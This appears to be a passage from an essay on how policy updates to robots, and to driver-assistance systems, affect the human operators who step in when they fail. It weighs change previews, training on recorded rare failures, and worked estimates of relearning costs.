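Notes with examples should work better, if Solomon and colleagues' results carry over to robots. Engineers would have to run both versions in many scenes, score the results and show operators the scenes where the scores differ widely. They can do this directly in simulation, but exactly the same scene never occurs twice in a real shop. *AutoPreview* (Shen, Wijayaratne and colleagues, 2021) proposes a related aid for drivers, a stand-in model that shows what an autopilot would do before anyone hands it the car. The preview is only as accurate as the model's imitation of the autopilot.

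Not every update needs to be explained to drivers. *A Network Analysis Approach to Quantifying Changes in ADAS from Over-the-Air Updates* (2023) presents a way to measure how much an update changes a driver-assistance system, which could help designers decide when drivers need to be taught about it. StatePoint's *Understanding Your Car's Evolving Technology*, a promotional article about research by Toyota and the University of Iowa, says drivers don't necessarily need to be taught about updates to features that work without driver action, such as automatic emergency braking.

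With recorded failures, operators could practice on rare events without waiting for them to happen. In the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Change in Mental Models of ADAS in Relation to Quantity and Quality* (2023), 16 people who had never used adaptive cruise control drove a simulator in four weekly sessions, each with five events. Half of them also met rare events, such as a car ahead straddling two lanes. After one session, these drivers understood the system as well as the others did after four. The groups were very small, and the researchers measured understanding with a questionnaire. Recordings leave out the feel of the controls, but they can still teach an operator which scenes to watch closely.

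Recordings can be collected quickly because a whole fleet fails more often than one operator can see. Suppose, based on the Tokyo figures, that 300 robots each handle 1,000 drinks a day and need help with 4% of them. Operators would then take over 12,000 times a day, and a failure type that accounts for 1% of takeovers would occur 120 times. The fleet would record ten examples in about two hours, whereas a single operator in the illustration waits ten shifts to see that many. If only one robot in ten had the new version, collecting them would take 20 hours. Someone must also sort the recordings and choose the typical ones, and operators have to spend paid time watching them after every update.

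### When a better policy is worth the relearning

An update that disrupts operators may still pay off. In the invented Marvin example, a worker with old habits earns 2 cents less per object than she would have without the update, and 0.2 cents more once she has relearned. If relearning takes 30 objects, she needs another 300 to break even, and another update may arrive before then. If accepting a wrong answer cost her 4 cents instead of 16, she would need another 120 objects instead of 300.

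Larger improvements can make up for more operator errors. If a new policy halves takeovers from 100 to 50 per shift, the operator can mishandle twice the share of them without spoiling more attempts. But she would also get half as much practice, so a failure type that still makes up 1% of takeovers would come up five times between updates instead of ten.

A policy update also leaves operators with two of the three kinds of schema they could have, those for the workplace and for the robot's body and controls, as long as engineers don't change the controls at the same time. Kim found that shared features helped drivers understand a new system, which suggests that the schemas operators keep also make the third kind easier to relearn.

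How much an update hinders operators probably depends on when they step in. Those who connect only after a failure have had little reason to learn how the policy usually behaves, so an update hinders them little. An operator who watches the robot and must step in before a can falls relies on knowing when that is likely to happen, and would be hindered most by an update that changes this without warning.
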